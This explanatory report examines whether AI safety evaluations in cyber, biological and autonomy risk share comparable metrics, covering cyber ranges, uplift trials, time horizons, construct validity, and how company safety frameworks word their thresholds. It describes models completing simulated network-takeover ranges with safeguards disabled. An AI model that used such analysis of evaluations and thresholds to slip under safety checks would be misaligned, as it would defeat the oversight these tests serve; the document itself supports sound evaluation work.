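# Common metrics across AI safety evaluations, and whether they measure the same thing

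## What it means for two safety tests to share a metric

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or whether the protections around the model would stop that harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent organisations run their own. Testers usually divide the possible harms into areas called risk domains and test each one separately. Three common domains are cyber attacks, biological weapons, and autonomous action, in which a model works for long stretches without human help.

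A metric is the rule that turns the results of a test into a number. In all three domains, results tend to be reported as a percentage, a multiple, a number of hours, or a threshold crossed or not crossed. These shared forms make results easy to compare, but whether the comparison is sound depends on what each number measures.

### The three domains and their tests

To test a model's cyber capabilities, testers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a multi-step attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that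 would set off an alarm. The model works through a harness, the set of tools, instructions and computing budget that the tester gives it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the harness for The Last Ones included the hacking tools of Kali Linux and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Biology tests can't include such a rehearsal, so they rely on questions or on trials with people. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results, treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Testers can instead run a controlled trial. In an example from the *Issue Brief* on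 safety evaluations by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, one group of people gets an AI model, another gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for making a pathogen. The uplift is how much better people do with the model than with a stated alternative, called the baseline, which in this example is web search.

A typical test of autonomy is a long software task that the model must finish alone. The research organisation METR first times people with relevant expertise doing the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses these times to define the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes.

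Developers base safety decisions on these results. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, and a test result is usually the evidence for whether a model has reached one. Governments act on results too. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and that the National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

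### From a concept to a number

Nobody can observe "biological risk" or "hacking ability" directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adopt a social-science description of how researchers turn such ideas into scores. Researchers start with a background concept, the broad and often contested set of meanings that people attach to a phrase. They narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the phrase to observable things. From that definition they build an instrument, which includes the questions, the scoring rules and the procedure for adding up the results. They then apply the instrument to a model to get a measurement.

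An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows how tests of the same risk can diverge as soon as testers define it. Its example is the worry that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. That might mean that the model can provide technically sound protocols for dangerous agents, or that access to the model gives a bad actor meaningful help in planning. A tester concerned with protocols will write biology questions and report the percentage of correct answers. A tester concerned with planning will time people as they draw up plans, with and without the model, and report the hours saved, which can't be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

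Wallach and colleagues separate disputes about how a concept is defined from disputes about the instrument used to measure it. A virology test may have a flawless answer key and still leave open whether knowing how to rescue a failed cell culture brings anyone much closer to a weapon. They add that an instrument that is valid in one context has to be examined again in another.

A test's construct is the property that testers want it to measure, such as the ability to attack a corporate network. The estimand is the quantity that a reported number estimates, including the population, the conditions and the rule for counting success. For The Last Ones, the estimand is roughly the probability that a particular model completes the range with a particular harness, 100 million tokens and no defenders. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that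 attack success rates, the shares of harmful requests for which a tester got a model to comply, can be compared only if their estimands are comparable.

### Five things that two tests can share

Two tests may share a label, a question form, a procedure, a unit or a construct. Sharing any one of these does not guarantee that they share the next.

Safety tests with the same name can measure different things. Two organisations may both publish a "cyber evaluation" even though one removed the model's safeguards to find the most it can do and the other left them on to find out what a user could extract. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first a maximal capability evaluation and the second a safeguard evaluation, but the distinction is rarely clear from a headline figure. AISI ran its Zero Energy range with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and cautioned that the results do not reflect performance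 with safeguards engaged. A model could therefore score 100% on that range and close to zero on a safeguard test.

Two safety tests can share a metric and still follow different procedures. Tests of hacking and of virology, for example, can both measure how much better people do with a model than without it. The result depends on who the people are, how long they have, and what resources they can use without the model. CSET cites a RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. If one trial recruits professionals and another recruits students, sharing a metric does very little to make their results comparable.

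The same procedure can also be scored in different units. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across those attempts, so its score could be reported as 30% or 69%. The unit also changes the size of its lead over the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the range but averaged 16 steps, and so scores 0% by completions and 50% by steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* uses a third unit, grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones.

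Finally, two tests can share a unit without measuring the same construct. A common unit is easy to create, as Kelley (1927) showed in a textbook on school testing. In Kelley's example, an imaginary class falls 0.2 points below the city average in reading and 2.0 points below it in arithmetic. Points on the two tests are not comparable, so Kelley divided each gap by the standard deviation of the scores on that test (8.0 for reading and 2.95 for arithmetic) and got gaps of 0.025 and 0.678 standard deviations. In this unit, the class is clearly weaker in arithmetic. But that conclusion assumes by convention that the average pupil in the city is equally good at both subjects, and reading and arithmetic are still different skills.

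Human working time has a similar weakness as a unit for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, partly with item response theory, a statistical model that jointly estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. If equal multiples of time differ this much within software, there is little reason to assume that 20 hours of network attack is as hard for a model as 20 hours of programming.

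### Three scores of 60%

Suppose a developer reports that one model scored 60% in all three domains. The model, the tests and the figures in the table are invented.

| | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the 60% counts | 6 of 10 attempts at one cyber range | 120 of 200 laboratory questions, each asked once | 30 of 50 software tasks, each tried once |
| Difficulty | About 20 hours of expert work, with no defenders | Virologists average 25% | 5 minutes to 16 hours of work; engineers finish nearly all of them |
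| Judge | A program that checks whether the target data left the network | An answer key written by virologists | Automated tests of the finished code |
| What one success is | A complete break-in, in simulation | One correct answer | One working piece of software |

These three figures are different quantities because their denominators count different things. The cyber figure estimates the chance that another attempt at the same range would succeed. With only ten attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 83%, and more attempts would narrow it but would not show how the model performs on other networks. In a similar real case, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in only 3 of 10. The biology figure has a narrower interval, about 53% to 67%, but that interval reflects uncertainty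 about other questions of the same kind, not about repeated attempts at one problem.

In the autonomy column, the score depends on the mix of tasks. Removing ten five-minute tasks, all of which the model solved, changes the result from 30 of 50 to 20 of 40, so the score drops from 60% to 50% even though the model has not changed. METR's actual suite is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. In an analysis of how modelling assumptions affect time horizons, METR (2026) judged that the selection of its roughly 230 tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method.

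A score of 60% means something different in each column because the tests differ in difficulty. It is more than twice the virologists' score and far below the engineers'. Human scores also need checking before they are used as a reference point, because people and models do not always take the same test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which is similar to the virology test, the human accuracy in the *Beam Model Technical Report* comes from experts who answered only subsets of questions matched to their expertise.

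Tests also differ in their judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success. There is little room for dispute when a program checks whether data left a network. An answer key depends on the judgment of the virologists who wrote it, and automated tests can pass code that a careful reviewer would reject.

The largest difference is in the consequences of a given score. An attacker who fails can often try again, and if attempts are independent, three tries at 60% give a 94% chance of at least one success. Someone who needs ten correct answers in a row to complete a laboratory procedure has, at 60% each, a chance of about 0.6%. Both calculations are crude, since real failures are rarely independent and a person in a laboratory can recover from bad advice, but they show how much the chance of eventual success can vary at the same percentage. Comparing the two settings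 on one scale would require an estimate of expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and a test score gives at most the chance of success.

### One name for two things, two names for one

Psychologists ran into this problem early in the history of mental testing. Kelley recounts an example from Edward Thorndike's work of 1904, in which people treat "college student" as a single concept even though it covers full-time and part-time students, beginners and graduates, and people in residence and people taking extension courses. Thorndike quoted a Professor Aikins, who had named this the "jingle" fallacy, the mistake of assuming that things with the same name are alike in other important ways. Treating the three scores of 60% as equivalent would be the same mistake. A model's name can also mislead in this way. The Mythos Preview that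 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts was a different version from the one that later completed it in 6 of 10.

Kelley added the opposite error, which he called the "jangle" fallacy, in which people use two names for what is basically one thing and come to believe in two things. His example was school achievement and intelligence. He estimated that tests of the two overlapped by at least 90% in what they measured. Any judgement that a child's intelligence differed from their achievement therefore had to rest on the remaining 10%, and he thought most such judgements were spurious.

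Jangle, the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names, is the less obvious danger in AI testing. Breaking into a network and finishing a long software project both take programming, persistence and recovery from mistakes. If models that score higher in one domain also tend to score higher in the other, both scores may largely reflect one latent factor, an unobserved trait inferred from that correlation. A developer that reports progress towards a cyber threshold and an autonomy threshold would then be reporting much the same fact twice.

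Deciding whether two tests measure the same property or only share a name for it requires evidence about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the construct it claims to measure. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance" and argues that the problem of validating one arises when no outside criterion is fully adequate as a standard. Researchers can check a test that claims to predict exam results against the results themselves, but they have no equivalent check for a test of anxiety. Most AI safety tests also lack such a check, since nobody will stage a biological attack to find out whether a test included the right questions.

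Cronbach and Meehl's remedy was to test the interpretation against several kinds of evidence. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire may measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition. If it also agrees with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, and is almost unrelated to career aims or social class, it becomes hard to argue that it measures ambition. Two tests of the same construct should correlate. When they do not, Cronbach and Meehl warned, the correlation alone cannot show whether the problem is with one test, the other, or the idea of the construct.

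For example, the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment). The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks.

A high correlation also doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that an intelligence question whose results correlated at 0.95 with schoolchildren's ages would be suspect. Release date is similar to age here. Newer AI models do better at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will correlate across models released over several years.

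Two tests can measure the same construct without sharing anything else. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature, which people first judged by touch and later by the height of a column of mercury. The two methods share no procedure or unit. People came to trust the thermometer because it broadly agreed with touch, because different observers got the same reading, and because it made other regularities clearer, such as the constancy of melting points. Physics eventually explained why mercury expands. AI testing has little of this supporting work so far. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies Cronbach and Meehl's idea to AI benchmarks and finds that validity has received limited attention. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* and found that only about half came with a justification that they measure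 what they should.

### What a minimum shared set would be for

A small set of metrics common to all three domains could serve several purposes, which do not all require the same kind of sharing.

One use of a shared metric is to compare developers. A government that wants to know which of two models is more capable at cyberattacks needs to test both on the same cyber range, with the same harness, budget and safeguard settings. It does not need the cyber score to be comparable with a biology score.

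Another purpose is to audit thresholds. When a developer declares that a model falls below a capability threshold, an outsider should be able to repeat the measurement and check the claim. A good key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign that a risk has risen to a level that needs action, helps with this. Its estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate, has to match the wording of the threshold, and a test of something related is not enough, even if it is well run.

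Tracking change over time is harder because tests become saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to separate them. The Last Ones had its first complete solution in April 2026, and by December AISI was reporting on Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. METR (2026) noted in January that even its updated suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Continuing a trend line after a test is replaced requires a unit that applies to both the old and new tests, and some reason to think that both measure the same construct.

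Small samples also make results harder to compare. The rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 on The Last Ones may be real progress, but if nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. Progress is the more likely explanation because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

Comparisons across domains are the most demanding because they require a common scale. Without one, we can't say that a model's biological risk has grown faster than its cyber risk, or that thresholds in the two domains are equally strict.

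Two questions therefore apply to every candidate for a common metric. Are developers, governments and independent testers settling on a small set of metrics to use across cyber, biological and autonomy risks? And where their results look alike, do the numbers estimate the same quantity?

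## Company thresholds for cyber and biological risk

The simplest result a developer can report is whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks with such thresholds, and each company asks roughly whether a model would significantly help an actor cause severe harm. If all three meant the same thing by this, their yes-or-no answers would be a shared metric.

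Whether company thresholds for cyber and biological risk measure the same thing depends on their wording: who gets the model's help, what they are trying to do, what they would have used without the model, how severe the harm would be, and who decides whether the threshold has been met.

### The versions in force in December 2026

Companies revise these documents often, so comparisons go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's web page on the policy, last updated on 2 December, lists no later version. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in a separate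 document on its legal duties, published in May 2026.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest comparison of the thresholds' wording, but it relies partly on earlier versions of the companies' policies. It uses version 3.0 for Google DeepMind, and for Anthropic it uses version 3.0 on cyber and 3.2 on biology. The cyber comparison still holds, because Google DeepMind has not changed its wording and Anthropic still has no cyber threshold. In biology, however, Google DeepMind added a lower level in April 2026 and Anthropic rewrote one of its two thresholds in May.

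### Biological thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one that mainly concerns new weapons. Google DeepMind has a critical capability level, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a new, lower tracked capability level for less severe harm. The table breaks all six thresholds into parts. OpenAI's wording is as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

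| Threshold | Which actor | Help with what | Compared with what | How severe | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining chemical or biological weapons and using them | Not stated | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | As above |
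| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | The tools of 2021 | Severe harm, as the framework defines it | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model acting alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new one with no human involved | Not stated | As above | As above |
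| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | A world without generative AI | Significant but not severe | An internal governance function |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | As above | The same kinds of attack, in reference scenarios | As above | Severe | As above |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are the most similar. Both concern a person with some scientific training and a type of weapon that already exists. Google DeepMind instead describes actors by their resources. A lone biology graduate and a militia with a laboratory but no scientists might both count as having low to medium resources, but only the graduate fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions.

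Google DeepMind also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic no longer covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is access to materials.

The higher thresholds have less in common. Anthropic's now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this leaves out other ways a model could contribute to a novel weapon. For example, a model could make an existing specialist ten times faster without replacing anyone. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had listed accelerating existing processes as one way to reach its higher threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold would probably cover the specialist example too, since it concerns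 help to an expert.

### What the help is compared with

The size of an uplift depends on the baseline, so a claim of uplift needs to state one. In a hypothetical test, teams drafting an attack plan score 20 points out of 100 with the tools of 2021, 30 with the best models of 2023, 45 with the best rival model now on sale, and 50 with a new model. The new model multiplies the score by 2.5 against the 2021 tools, by about 1.7 against the 2023 models, and by only about 1.1 against its rival. If the threshold were a doubling of the score, the new model would cross it only when compared with the 2021 tools.

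OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines sound similar but exclude different things. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, so it leaves out everything that has appeared since, including new laboratory services and published research. Google DeepMind's leaves out only AI. As non-AI tools improve, people will do better under Google DeepMind's baseline but not under OpenAI's, so the same model will show less uplift when measured against Google DeepMind's.

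Neither baseline is easy to recreate in a trial. Ordinary internet access is the obvious substitute, but the internet now includes AI-written pages and other companies' chatbots. In the planning trial that Anthropic described in February, the comparison group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. That condition doesn't match the wording of any threshold in the table.

Meta applies a stricter test. In the policy text that METR reproduces, Meta asks whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a model would not meet this threshold if another tool could enable the same scenario, even if both were very dangerous.

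After a model crosses a threshold, Google DeepMind may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well protected they are when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival offers similar abilities with few safeguards, the company reasons that its own release adds little risk. The release decision can therefore take existing AI models into account, even though the threshold was measured against a world without generative AI. Anthropic also allows arguments about marginal risk, meaning the risk its systems add to what other AI systems already pose. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the risk report.

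### How severe, and who decides

The companies use similar words for severity, but the figures behind those words differ widely. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19, and its February report cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from that pandemic. Google DeepMind gives no figure in the threshold itself. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, sets a much lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that the law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The 50-person figure is about five orders of magnitude below the low end of the COVID-19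 estimate.

In February, Anthropic described the threat from novel weapons as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The threshold now in force includes events comparable in size to COVID-19. The company has therefore lowered the level of harm needed to meet the threshold, while narrowing the kind of help that counts.

All three developers judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on risk assessments. Anthropic must commission an outside review if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that has crossed its separate threshold for automated AI research is heavily redacted. Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself trigger an outside review.

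### Cyber thresholds

The three companies differ more on cyber risk than on biological risk, because one of them sets no cyber threshold. The same people make the decisions for both risks. The OpenAI entries below paraphrase the text that Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

| Threshold | Which actor | Help with what | Compared with what | How severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | – | – | – |
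| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Not stated | Severe harm, as the framework defines it |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a broad goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or planning and running new kinds of attack | Not stated | As above |
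| Google DeepMind, critical level | Not stated | High-impact cyber attacks | A world without generative AI | Severe |

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks might pose serious risks, but that it did not yet know where the threshold should be. Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category without settling that question. Anterola and colleagues point out that the company still tests for cyber capabilities, but its policy no longer commits it to any particular safeguard when results are high.

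One possible reason is that Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a cyber attack may fall short of that. Anthropic also wrote in its February report that robust defences are harder to build against biological and chemical weapons than against cyber attacks. Mowshowitz accepted that cyber risk may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but argued that in practice the company needs to deal with it. Google DeepMind also gives weight to defence, but it keeps a cyber threshold and cites the potential for automated defence only as a reason not to recommend the most expensive protection against theft of the model.

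### What a model can do and what harm it adds

OpenAI's High cyber threshold describes a capability, which a tester could in principle check by giving a model a set of reasonably well-defended networks and counting how many it breaks into without help. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on additional expected harm on a severe scale, so a tester would also need to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would have succeeded without it, and how much damage each successful attack would cause.

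Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. A model that breaks into most of the test networks unaided, for example, has the capability OpenAI describes. But the criminals who might use it may already have more stolen access than they can turn into money, or defenders may run the model first and repair the flaws it finds. In either case, the extra harm could be too small to reach the severe scale that Google DeepMind's threshold requires.

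A similar case in biology would be a model that enables a novice to produce a known toxin that can kill only a few people at a time. Google DeepMind's critical level would not cover this model, but the sentence that sets OpenAI's High threshold would, if read on its own, because it mentions known threats and doesn't specify an amount of harm.

The contrast is less sharp in practice than on paper, because both companies end up testing what a model can do. Google DeepMind derives its levels by tracing the main routes to severe harm and identifying the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for each. It then tests for those capabilities and assesses the model as if it had no safeguards. The difference is that Google DeepMind's conclusion also depends on a theory of how capability leads to harm, so two testers with identical scores but different theories could reach opposite conclusions.

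OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cyber also differ. The biology threshold compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, while the cyber threshold has no baseline and doesn't specify who would be using the model. A model rated High for biology has therefore met a different kind of test from one rated High for cyber. Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind defines its thresholds for both risks in nearly the same words.

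Anterola and colleagues think a common cyber threshold is feasible at the level of OpenAI's High, since Google DeepMind's threshold describes roughly the same harm. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. The other two companies' cyber thresholds would not give an equivalent warning.

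OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has crossed". Anthropic used the same kind of wording when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Both companies reported that they could not show their model to be below the threshold, a result that depends on the available evidence as well as on the model. A table that recorded these results as "crossed" would overstate what the companies found.

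### What twelve company policies have in common

A wider survey by METR in December 2025 found more agreement, though mostly about procedure. METR counted how many of twelve developers' published policies included each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
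| Security for the model's weights (the files that store what it has learned) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |

None of the three elements found in every policy concerns measurement. Full elicitation, a serious effort to find the most a model can do, is the least common element. Without it, a developer may report that its model is below the threshold only because it tried less hard than another developer to find the model's limits. The three policies without capability thresholds came from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

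METR recorded whether a company's policy contained an element, not whether two companies meant the same thing by it, and cautioned that each policy is unique. The count also predates Anthropic's 2026 decision to separate what it would do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) similarly reports an emerging consensus on which risks a framework should cover, including biological and advanced cyber threats, but finds that developers still set their thresholds in different ways. The Forum is an association of developers that includes all three companies, so it is well placed to know what its members agree on, but it is not an independent judge of whether that agreement is adequate.

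*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks more strictly, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so nearly half of the available marks were for things that no company was fully doing. Among the most common gaps, companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

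These percentages are scores for written frameworks, so a company with a thorough framework could score well and still have a dangerous model. If a framework loses marks for having no numerical risk tolerance, its low score also partly reflects the scorers' view that such numbers are necessary, which several developers reject.

### When a company cannot tell

Anthropic has tried to apply a biological threshold for longer than most companies. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly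 because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial was finished.

The February report shows how different tests can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had set numerical cutoffs for some of its tests. On one set of virology tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.91, above the cutoff of 0.8. In the planning trial, the older Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 2.53, just short of the cutoff of 2.8, and Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6.

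Anthropic gave three reasons why such scores don't settle the question. It is unsure who the attackers would be and how skilled they are. Experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn in the laboratory and can't easily get from text. And testers have to use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Adding more test questions would not remove these doubts, because they concern how well a test score predicts what would happen in a real attack, which is a problem of construct validity.

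Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. That is cautious, but it makes the threshold less useful as a public signal. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. It is also uncertain whether its models have reached the higher threshold. According to an article carried by Webull, Anthropic stopped short in its August 2026 risk report of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. It rated that risk as low, with substantial uncertainty.

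### The case for qualitative thresholds

Most developers describe their thresholds in words and leave the choice of tests open. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, argues that this allows flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance. It explained that such tests can miss new risks or signal danger well before the real point of concern. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

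Anthropic's results support the argument about false alarms. Every Claude model in its February comparison beat the 22.1% average of human experts on a virology test, including models that the company considers weak enough to need only basic safeguards. If Anthropic had defined its threshold as outscoring virologists, those models would have crossed it.

The same change removed the sixfold safety buffer that the first version of the policy had required between a model's tested level and the threshold. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the model, because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

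Outsiders can't easily check the result of a company's risk assessment. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment looks like, and thinks the best remedy would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anterola and colleagues worry that if nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can relax its own while claiming to meet the same commitments as its rivals, who then come under competitive pressure to do the same.

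METR found that xAI and Magic do rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of risk or other suitable metrics. Because each company chooses its own measures, two companies could both comply and still have thresholds that can't be compared.

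The case for stating thresholds in words rather than numbers is stronger for biology than for cyber. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn company thresholds into minimum standards that an outsider could audit. They produced a provisional calculation for cyber, although many of its inputs are their own assumptions. They found the public evidence on biology too thin to support any number.

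## The same metric names across hundreds of benchmarks

A company that states its thresholds in words still has to choose tests, and those tests produce numbers with names such as accuracy or refusal rate. These are shared metrics only if testers use each name for the same quantity. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Three large reviews have examined how benchmarks turn answers into scores.

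### The three reviews

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. One sheet lists the benchmarks, and another gives each metric's formula, how testers calculate it, and where it departs from the standard definition.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 new safety benchmarks from conference papers and preprints, including tests of bias, privacy and robustness. The team coded the benchmarks in batches and stopped finding new patterns after about 160, but continued to 210 to make sure. This method is better for finding kinds of problems than for estimating how common each one is, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends.

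Bean and colleagues reviewed language model benchmarks in general, not only those about safety. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts select and code the final 445. A second expert coded a sample of 46 papers. Agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### One name, several quantities

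In Solanke's catalogue, accuracy is always the number of correct answers divided by the total, but what counts as correct depends on the benchmark. GuardEval counts correct moderation labels, SimpleQA counts correct answers to short factual questions, and RuLES counts cases where a model obeyed explicit rules.

F1 is a score for tests in which a system has to find certain items, such as harmful messages. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the system flags:

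F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a filter reviews 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 100 messages, 80 of them correctly, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. A tester could instead compute F1 for the harmless messages. The filter passes 900 messages, 880 of them correctly, which gives an F1 of 0.98. Averaging the two F1 scores gives a "macro F1" of 0.89. All three scores come from the same 1,000 decisions, 96% of which are correct.

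Papers calculate F1 in different ways. According to Solanke, GuardEval reports a macro F1 for moderation categories, while MiniCheck calculates F1 for individual factual claims.

In two other families, safety score and detection recall, the judge and the method of combining results can also vary. *NESSiE* (Bertram and Geiping, 2026) uses a safety score to measure whether a model withholds information from people who are not authorised to have it. CASTLE uses one for safety tailored to individual students, and MedSafetyBench uses one for medicine. Detection recall includes a metric from EVMbench, a test of security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). "Not stated" means that Solanke's article does not name the judge.

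| Metric | What it counts | Judge | Method of combining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, NESSiE | Cases in which the model does not leak forbidden information | Keyword matching | Share of cases |
| Safety score, CASTLE | Safety of answers for a particular student | Not stated | Equal weights |
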